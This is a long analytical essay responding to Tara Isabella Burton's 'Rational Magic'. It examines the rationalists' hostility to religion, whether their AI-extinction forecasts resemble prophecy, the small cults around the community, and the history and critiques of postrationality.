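The Sequences are openly hostile to religion. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), Yudkowsky compares religion to a dead canary in a coal mine. Throwing out the bird does not fix the air, and he thinks getting rid of religion would likewise leave the bad reasoning that made it possible. He therefore asks what a class could teach, without ever mentioning religion, so that five years later more of its students would have lost their faith than in a control group. His answer is mostly general rules of thinking, such as what counts as evidence and how to tell a real answer from one that just stops people asking.

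Burton quotes the phrase "raise the sanity waterline" as the purpose of the Center for Applied Rationality, and uses it as a heading. She does not mention that Yudkowsky wanted the water to rise until "religion goes underwater". That goal makes the later talks on Tarot look like a bigger change than she suggests.

But Yudkowsky did not want to get rid of the feelings that religion inspires. In *Mundane Magic*, on Read the Sequences, he describes part of the rationalist ethos as "binding yourself emotionally to an absolutely lawful reductionistic universe", one without souls or magic, and placing all one's hope in it. He then lists ordinary human abilities as if they were spells. Speech becomes Vibratory Telepathy, and writing becomes Psychometric Tracery, which lets a reader share the thoughts of people who died thousands of years ago. The last is the ability to think, which he calls the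 Ultimate Power. Whoever has it carries "a smaller, imperfect echo of the entire universe" and can use that echo to search for a path to any future they want.

This passage is better evidence for Burton than the line from HPMOR about Harry wanting to become a god. It is non-fiction, it comes from the rationalists' founding texts, and in it Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as nearly omnipotent. The vow to put all one's hope in the universe also resembles a prayer.

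But he is joking, and the joke depends on nobody having magic. The reader is meant to recognize these marvels as speech and writing, and to be as impressed by them as by a wizard. He also makes fun of the Ultimates, who have a "suspiciously self-serving" argument for their own moral importance. Many of them die because the echo of the world in their heads is wrong, a danger that would not worry a magician who believed that the will shapes reality.

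Yudkowsky takes the same attitude in a group of posts called *Joy In The Merely Real*. He writes that if dragons were common enough to keep in zoos and zebras were mythical, some people would ignore the dragons and chase rumours of zebras. He thinks such people will always be disappointed, because they want only things that don't exist. He ends *If You Demand Magic, Magic Won't Help* by deciding that if he is going to feel strongly or help people anywhere, he "may as well do it in reality".

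Burton is right that the rationalists wanted enchantment, but if she thinks they found it in the same place as the people who took up the occult, she is mistaken. The posts may not have given readers enough of it, since her former rationalists had access to them and still felt deprived. Admiring one's own eyesight is something people do alone, so it may not make up for a lack of friends.

### Prophecy or forecast?

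Critics most often call the rationalists religious because of what they believe about AI. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, calls such beliefs "salvation stories" and uses headings like "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". The beliefs do resemble a religious story. They predict the arrival of a being far greater than humans, which may destroy everyone or, if people prepare properly, may end disease and death. Yudkowsky warned of the danger early and at great length, and his readers changed their careers to help him, while most of the world took no notice.

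Yudkowsky's warning about AI differs in some details from Christian accounts of the end of the world. In many of those accounts, the faithful are saved and the rest are not. In his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superhuman AI would kill everyone, including people who believed the warning. His warning is also conditional, since companies could choose not to build it, but some religious prophecies are like this too. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, and God spared them when they repented.

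Even if the forecast that AI will kill everyone exactly resembled a religious belief, that would not prove it wrong. The resemblance may explain why people find the forecast attractive, but its truth depends on what engineers can build and whether they can control it. In 1948, when Lewis wrote the essay that Miles adapted, a critic could have described the fear of atomic war as an apocalypse with physicists for prophets, but the bombs were real.

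The likeness can still matter to someone who has to take the forecast on trust. Most people can't judge the technical arguments themselves, so they reasonably ask whether the people making them are reliable, and a group that badly wanted a story about saving the world would be less reliable. The more serious part of Duncan's case is that the community's history matters because its alumni now ask the public to trust them about AI. The answer has to come from the arguments themselves, or from people who reached the same conclusion without belonging to the group.

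There are now many such people. In The New Atlantis Burton called AI risk "Yudkowsky's pet concern", which was already out of date. On 30 May 2023, soon after her essay appeared, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. In October 2025 they backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

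Neither man came out of the rationalist community. Hinton has said he changed his mind because many copies of a digital model can learn different things and then share them almost instantly, which brains cannot do. Readers can follow that argument without having read the Sequences. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2023, but the experts' disagreement was over a technical question.

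The rationalists helped spread the concern about AI. Guests invited to the 2025 ceremony included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Religion News Service, so agreement inside those companies is not fully independent evidence. But rationalists disagree about AI more than believers usually disagree about an article of faith. Engineered pandemics outranked AI in the 2014 census, and one of the organisers in Berkeley said that she was "not as doomy" as Arnold but found extinction plausible.

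### "How much cultishness and where?"

People who call a movement a religion often mean that it is a cult, and the rationalists worried about this long before Burton wrote. In Read the Sequences' *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly resist, just as a house in a hot climate warms up once the air conditioning is off. This holds even if the cause is good or is called "rationality". He thinks people should ask how much cultishness there is and where, not "Cultish, yes or no?" Elsewhere in Read the Sequences, he mocks people who conclude that their group is fine because it doesn't deprive members of sleep as cults do, since a group can lack that trait and still be a cult.

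The warning did not work for everyone. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in and around the community. The most notorious are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups and, as a rationalist, had unusual access. The sources included exes and the father of a child's best friend. Despite these ties, Brennan bluntly rejects as untrue the Sequences' implicit promise that readers can learn to solve all their problems and join a small elite who will shape the future of humanity.

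One of these groups was Leverage Research, the think tank whose interest in energy healers Burton cites. According to Brennan, its researchers came to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. The term was a metaphor at first, but over time many of them became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding who would fetch the groceries came to mean working around somebody's belief in demons, and in the end rival factions fought each other with occult rituals. Burton could have used this example, since it is the clearest case of people close to the rationalists adopting the kind of magical belief that she attributes to the metatribe.

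Beliefs about AI also contributed to the harm. Someone who expects humanity to go extinct soon may see little point in being a nurse or a novelist, and Brennan notes that many such people lack the skills for AI safety research. They join any project that might help, and the unlucky ones end up in an abusive group. Most interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves were the core of the problem, more than isolation or a manipulative leader.

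But the same belief helped Mike Blume. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the "lightcone", meaning all of the future that people can still affect, depended on his learning to program. He did learn, and his depression eased. Brennan thinks the difference is that healthy groups worked on things outside themselves, such as software or papers for the public, while the harmful ones spent hours analysing one another's minds. Brennan interviewed only ten people and did not compare rationalists with other subcultures, so she cannot show that they produce more cults than anyone else in the Bay Area, where groups devoted to the inner life are common. She considers the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", and says "vegan-inclusive summer barbeques" are more typical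 of it than cultish devotion.

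## How rationalists, postrationalists and others replied

No prominent rationalist appears to have published a full-length reply to "Rational Magic". Shorter reactions may well exist in comment threads or on Twitter, where many of the people Burton describes do their writing. The responses that appeared in May 2023 came mostly from outsiders. Rationalists had already been arguing with postrationalists for years, and although those arguments were not replies to Burton, they are relevant to several of her claims.

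### Readers of the essay

The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *The Woo-Woo Idiocy of Our Tech Overlords* (2023) reprints five paragraphs of Burton's essay and adds a sarcastic line about trusting "these people" to create their own money and push artificial intelligence on everyone. But the first of those paragraphs is about Jordan Peterson, TikTok witches and the New Right, whom Burton treats as separate from the postrationalists, and the others mostly describe bloggers and pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Burton is partly responsible for the confusion of these people with tech leaders. She promises in her subtitle to explain why "a Silicon Valley culture" is going woo, and she ties the rationalists to the industry's founders through Peter Thiel's donations and the story that Elon Musk met the singer Grimes over a rationalist meme.

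On MetaFilter, where chavenet linked the essay, the main complaint was that Burton is too gentle on the far right. Some readers called the whole scene Nazi. One who had spent time around the scene's accounts also disliked its friendliness to Nazism, but thought it unfair to blame everyone in what was less a group than "a vibe on Twitter". After another reader pointed out that social conservatives had founded the magazine, the first reader decided to reconsider the essay's "apparently neutral presentations".

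The complaint is partly fair. Burton does write that rationalists tolerated "the odd fascist" in their comment sections, and that the metatribe's openness brings it uncomfortably close to right-wing circles. But she attributes the second judgment to unnamed "progressive critics" and does not investigate it. She also introduces Zero H. P. Lovecraft by follower count without mentioning the account's politics, which the MetaFilter readers considered the most important thing about it. None of this shows how common such politics are among postrationalists, since the readers relied only on their own impressions.

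Two of their comments explain what the two camps have in common more simply than Burton does. One reader thought that many of these people had kept their "firm conviction of their possession of rare truths" and changed only how they arrived at them. On this view, the camps share a temperament and need not share a doctrine about human godliness. Another remembered T. M. Luhrmann's *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft*, a study of modern British magic, and was struck by how much the magicians' mindset resembled programmers'. A spell and a program both require the right symbols in the right order, so a programmer might enjoy magic without wanting to become a god.

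Writing from a religious perspective in Mind Matters' *The Rational Magicians* (2023), Peter Biles praised Burton and blamed the postrationalists' troubles on materialism, the view that nothing exists beyond the physical. He argued that materialism could no longer give the rationalists a reason to do good, and wondered how long their successors could enjoy the benefits of religion without a transcendent moral order. Burton's interviewees do not quite support this argument. Alterman and the other former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism say that the work had made them, or the people around them, less alive, but not that they stopped seeing why lives were worth saving.

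*Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (Mosaic, 2023) summarized the essay as a story about programmers losing faith in "gizmos and apps". That summary misses what was unusual about the rationalists, who had put their faith in better reasoning. The word "pseudo-religious" is also harsher than anything Burton writes, although it fits her complaint that the postrationalists care little whether religion is true.

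### "Way too post to have a shared thesis"

Rationalists had long been annoyed by how hard it was to say what postrationalists believed. On 19 December 2020 Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that postrationalists were "way too post to have a shared thesis". If he was right that they shared no doctrine, Burton could not have found one underlying both camps.

An anonymous writer quoted the tweet a year later in *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) and disagreed with it, despite also rejecting postrationalism. The writer thought three ideas, broadly interpreted, covered 90% of what postrationalists were about. The first is that people who want to succeed should sometimes prefer useful beliefs to true ones. The second is that there are no universal laws, whether of thought or physics. The third is a more or less Buddhist objection to the negativity of the rationalist worldview and its utilitarian style.

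Much of Burton's reporting fits this list. Her postrationalists care more about what religion does than whether it is true, Chapman doubts that any fixed system can capture meaning, and Alterman grew tired of choosing friends for their usefulness. But the list doesn't mention becoming a god, which a critic who had come across such an embarrassing belief would probably have included.

The case for useful beliefs starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers you two boxes. One contains a small sum. The other contains a million dollars if the being predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Yudkowsky would take only the second box, because people who do so end up rich. The anonymous writer concludes that "irrational" behaviour can be beneficial. However, a person who takes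 one box need not believe anything false about either box, so the puzzle does not show that false beliefs are useful.

Sonya Mann, whom the writer quotes, has a better argument. She says that facts give people an edge only when they act on a belief and would suffer for being wrong. Otherwise, she thinks, it is rational to believe whatever is most advantageous, which is often whatever is in fashion. But people seldom know in advance which beliefs will matter. Someone might adopt their friends' opinion of vaccines because nothing depends on it, then have a child and need to decide whether to vaccinate them.

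*Why I'm Not A Postrat* also gives a different account from Burton's of why people left. The writer thinks the slogan "rationality is winning" was a serious mistake and probably the worst piece of marketing in the Sequences. It turned rationality into a kind of prosperity gospel, the Christian teaching that faith brings wealth, and people lost interest when the prosperity did not come. Methods for beating other people, such as tricks for picking stocks, tend to stop working once rivals copy them. Social media then rewarded outrage and punished clear thinking, and some of those who noticed became "quieter and more ironic" to protect themselves. That could explain the mixture of sincerity and joking that Burton found on Vogel's Twitter account. The writer offers no interviews or figures, but people may well have left because they felt cheated or unsafe, without any longing for the sacred.

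### The danger of salvaging woo

Burton writes that woo began to look to rationalists like "territory to be mined for new insights". *Salvage Epistemology*, a LessWrong post that was online by July 2023, warns against this sort of mining. It describes a habit of treating woo as a mixture of metaphor and nonsense, and trying to work out what the metaphors refer to. Its examples include religion, psychics, bodywork and chaos magic. The post therefore supports Burton's claim that rationalists were exploring such things.

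The post argues that the habit is safe for some people and dangerous for others. A very analytical programmer who would never believe in energy healing might still learn from a healer to notice muscle tension and body language. But the programmer's friends may copy the habit without the same resistance, and for them it "disarms an important piece of their immune system". The author wanted rationalists to do less of this and to give more warnings when they did.

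Commenters objected from both sides. One, Valentine, thought it disrespectful to treat other adults like children who need protection from ideas, and also pointed out that a true idea can look like woo to someone who has not yet accepted it. Other readers suggested examples, including Newton's gravity, which seemed occult to many of his contemporaries because it acted across empty space. The example shows that a strange idea may be right, but not that strangeness makes an idea more likely to be right. Newton's theory won people over by predicting the movements of the planets, and no one has had comparable success with Tarot.

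Another commenter thought the practice was bad for everybody, programmers included, because avoiding such things "is how you stay sufficiently rational". Brennan's account of Leverage Research, where "demons" stopped being a metaphor, supports this harsher view. Leverage's researchers studied minds for a living, but their analytical habits did not protect them. The person who wrote the warning wondered in the comments whether a text on intention research, Leverage's subject, fitted the pattern, but had only skimmed it.

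One reader reached a more moderate position by asking how salvaging differs from ordinary good reasoning. If a healer reports that clients leave feeling calmer, that is some evidence that they do, but hardly any evidence for the healer's theory of energy. A careful person can keep the observation and drop the explanation, just as they might with a scientific paper whose results seem sounder than its theory. People may not usually be this careful, though. Another commenter suspected that "salvage" was mostly an excuse rationalists gave one another for their interest in woo.

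### A reading group in Berkeley

Gordon Seidoh Worley, one of the first people to call himself a postrationalist, gives an insider's account in *A Short History of Postrationality*, a talk he had the AI model Claude turn into an essay. He says the story began at a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015, where he and two friends started discussing Robert Kegan, a psychologist who thinks adults keep developing through distinct stages. Worley and one of the friends were still talking at sunrise. They formed a book club that met every two or three weeks to work out how to be rationalists but "actually win".

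They were frustrated by the results of rationality training. Many of their friends had taken workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality and were no better at getting what they wanted from life. The group came to think that practice was missing, because a person could reason carefully about how to live and still be unable to do it.

Their reading fits that diagnosis. They began with *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that Worley calls "secretly a book about Zen". Keith Johnstone's *Impro*, on improvised theatre, introduced them to trance and mask work, in which an actor puts on a mask and lets its character take over. They read two of Kegan's books and used his interview manual to assess one another's stage of development. They also read Chapman's *Meaningness* and the blog Ribbonfarm, which put them in touch with people who had reached similar ideas without having been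 rationalists. The group later drifted apart, and the wider scene moved to Twitter.

Burton does not mention this circle. Her account begins with people who felt starved of meaning, and she dates the opening to woo to the late 2010s. Worley's begins several years earlier, with people who wanted the rationalists' own promise of success to come true. Both accounts treat Chapman and Ribbonfarm as central and then move to Twitter. The motives they describe are also more alike than they first seem. Worley says he used to be depressed and anxious, with low self-esteem, and that thinking about it arguably made it worse, which is much like what Alterman told Burton.

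Worley's account is also incomplete. A commenter reminded him that Scott Alexander's 2014 map of the community had already included Chapman and the Ribbonfarm writers, and that the blogger Darcey Riley had published a table of contents for postrationality the same year. Worley agreed he had forgotten Riley's post and asked readers to treat his talk as one "data point". Postrationality probably had several origins, and Burton's interviewees may have come to it through different ones.

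Worley's hopes for it are harder to reconcile with Burton's ending. He practises Zen, which he says freed him from the stories he told himself and let him engage "directly with the world as it is". He understands its final insight to be that self and other are not separate. He wants people to be humble enough about their knowledge that they could doubt whether the thermos in their hand is a thermos. Burton does say that postrationalists dream of "experiencing oneness", but she counts this as a form of human godliness. Worley is trying to stop imposing his ideas on the world, which is nearly the opposite of believing that people create it.

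### Is anything left for postrationality to add?

After Worley's talk, someone objected that if rationality means whatever wins, as Yudkowsky often put it, then anything that works is already part of it. On this view, a rationalist who learns that meditation helps should meditate, and nobody needs a new name for doing so. Worley said he had answered this objection many times before. He accepts that an ideal rationality might include everything he wants, but his complaint is about what rationalists actually do.

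Worley thinks the typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist". Logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by logic or can be tested by experience. Worley describes them more loosely, as people who hoped to build a complete and accurate account of the universe from first principles. He says that rationalists deny sharing this hope but act as if a good enough map of reality would let them do without reality itself.

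"The map is not the territory" is among the first things rationalists learn, so Worley is accusing them of ignoring their own motto. They may well do so, but his talk has few of the examples he needs to show it. He admits that his arguments sometimes "veer into the world of psychologizing people". A reader questioned whether the philosophical error matters much in practice. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, but this has no effect on high-school mathematics. Worley replied that such errors matter occasionally, for example when someone tries to prove that an AI is aligned with human flourishing. The proof would have to spell out assumptions that people normally share without noticing.

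The Berkeley group did not measure whether its own methods worked either. When asked about this, Worley said that fifteen years ago most of his days were a three or four out of ten, and now every day is a nine. He gives Buddhism much of the credit. His improvement is weak evidence, because many people's lives improve over fifteen years. He also held the rationality workshops to a stricter standard, judging them by whether a whole circle of friends had improved.

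Worley agrees with the critics about the label. He "almost very quickly regretted" it, because it gives cover to people who never learned to reason carefully. To an outsider, someone who has mastered explicit reasoning and found its limits can sound like someone who dislikes thinking. *Outline of Metarationality*, an older post that he no longer fully endorses, presents metarationality as a stage people reach from rationality. He still holds that nobody can skip the rationalist stage. The theory explains the confusion, but it also makes him hard to argue with, since he can always suppose that a rationalist who disagrees has not yet reached the later stage.

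A LessWrong discussion in 2026 suggests that the confusion is common. One sceptical participant had met three sorts of people at a few postrationalist meetups: some indistinguishable from rationalists, some fairly ordinary people who did not think much about how to reason, and some who believed in astrology, karma or UFOs and had gained no insight from it. The sceptic guessed that the rationalist approach was right about 80% of the time and common sense was better for the rest, but that the people at the meetups did not switch to common sense at the right moments. They did have better social skills than rationalists, which the sceptic attributed mostly to their being more like everyone else.

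Another participant, who also had limited experience of the meetups, defended a kind of postrationalist who reasons well but is also willing to act on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Worley shared the sceptic's low opinion of today's postrationalists, and said that people should ideally train in rationality first and then learn where it fails. By that standard, Vogel, who ran a rationalist reading group, could qualify as a postrationalist, but many followers of the Twitter accounts Burton mentions probably could not.
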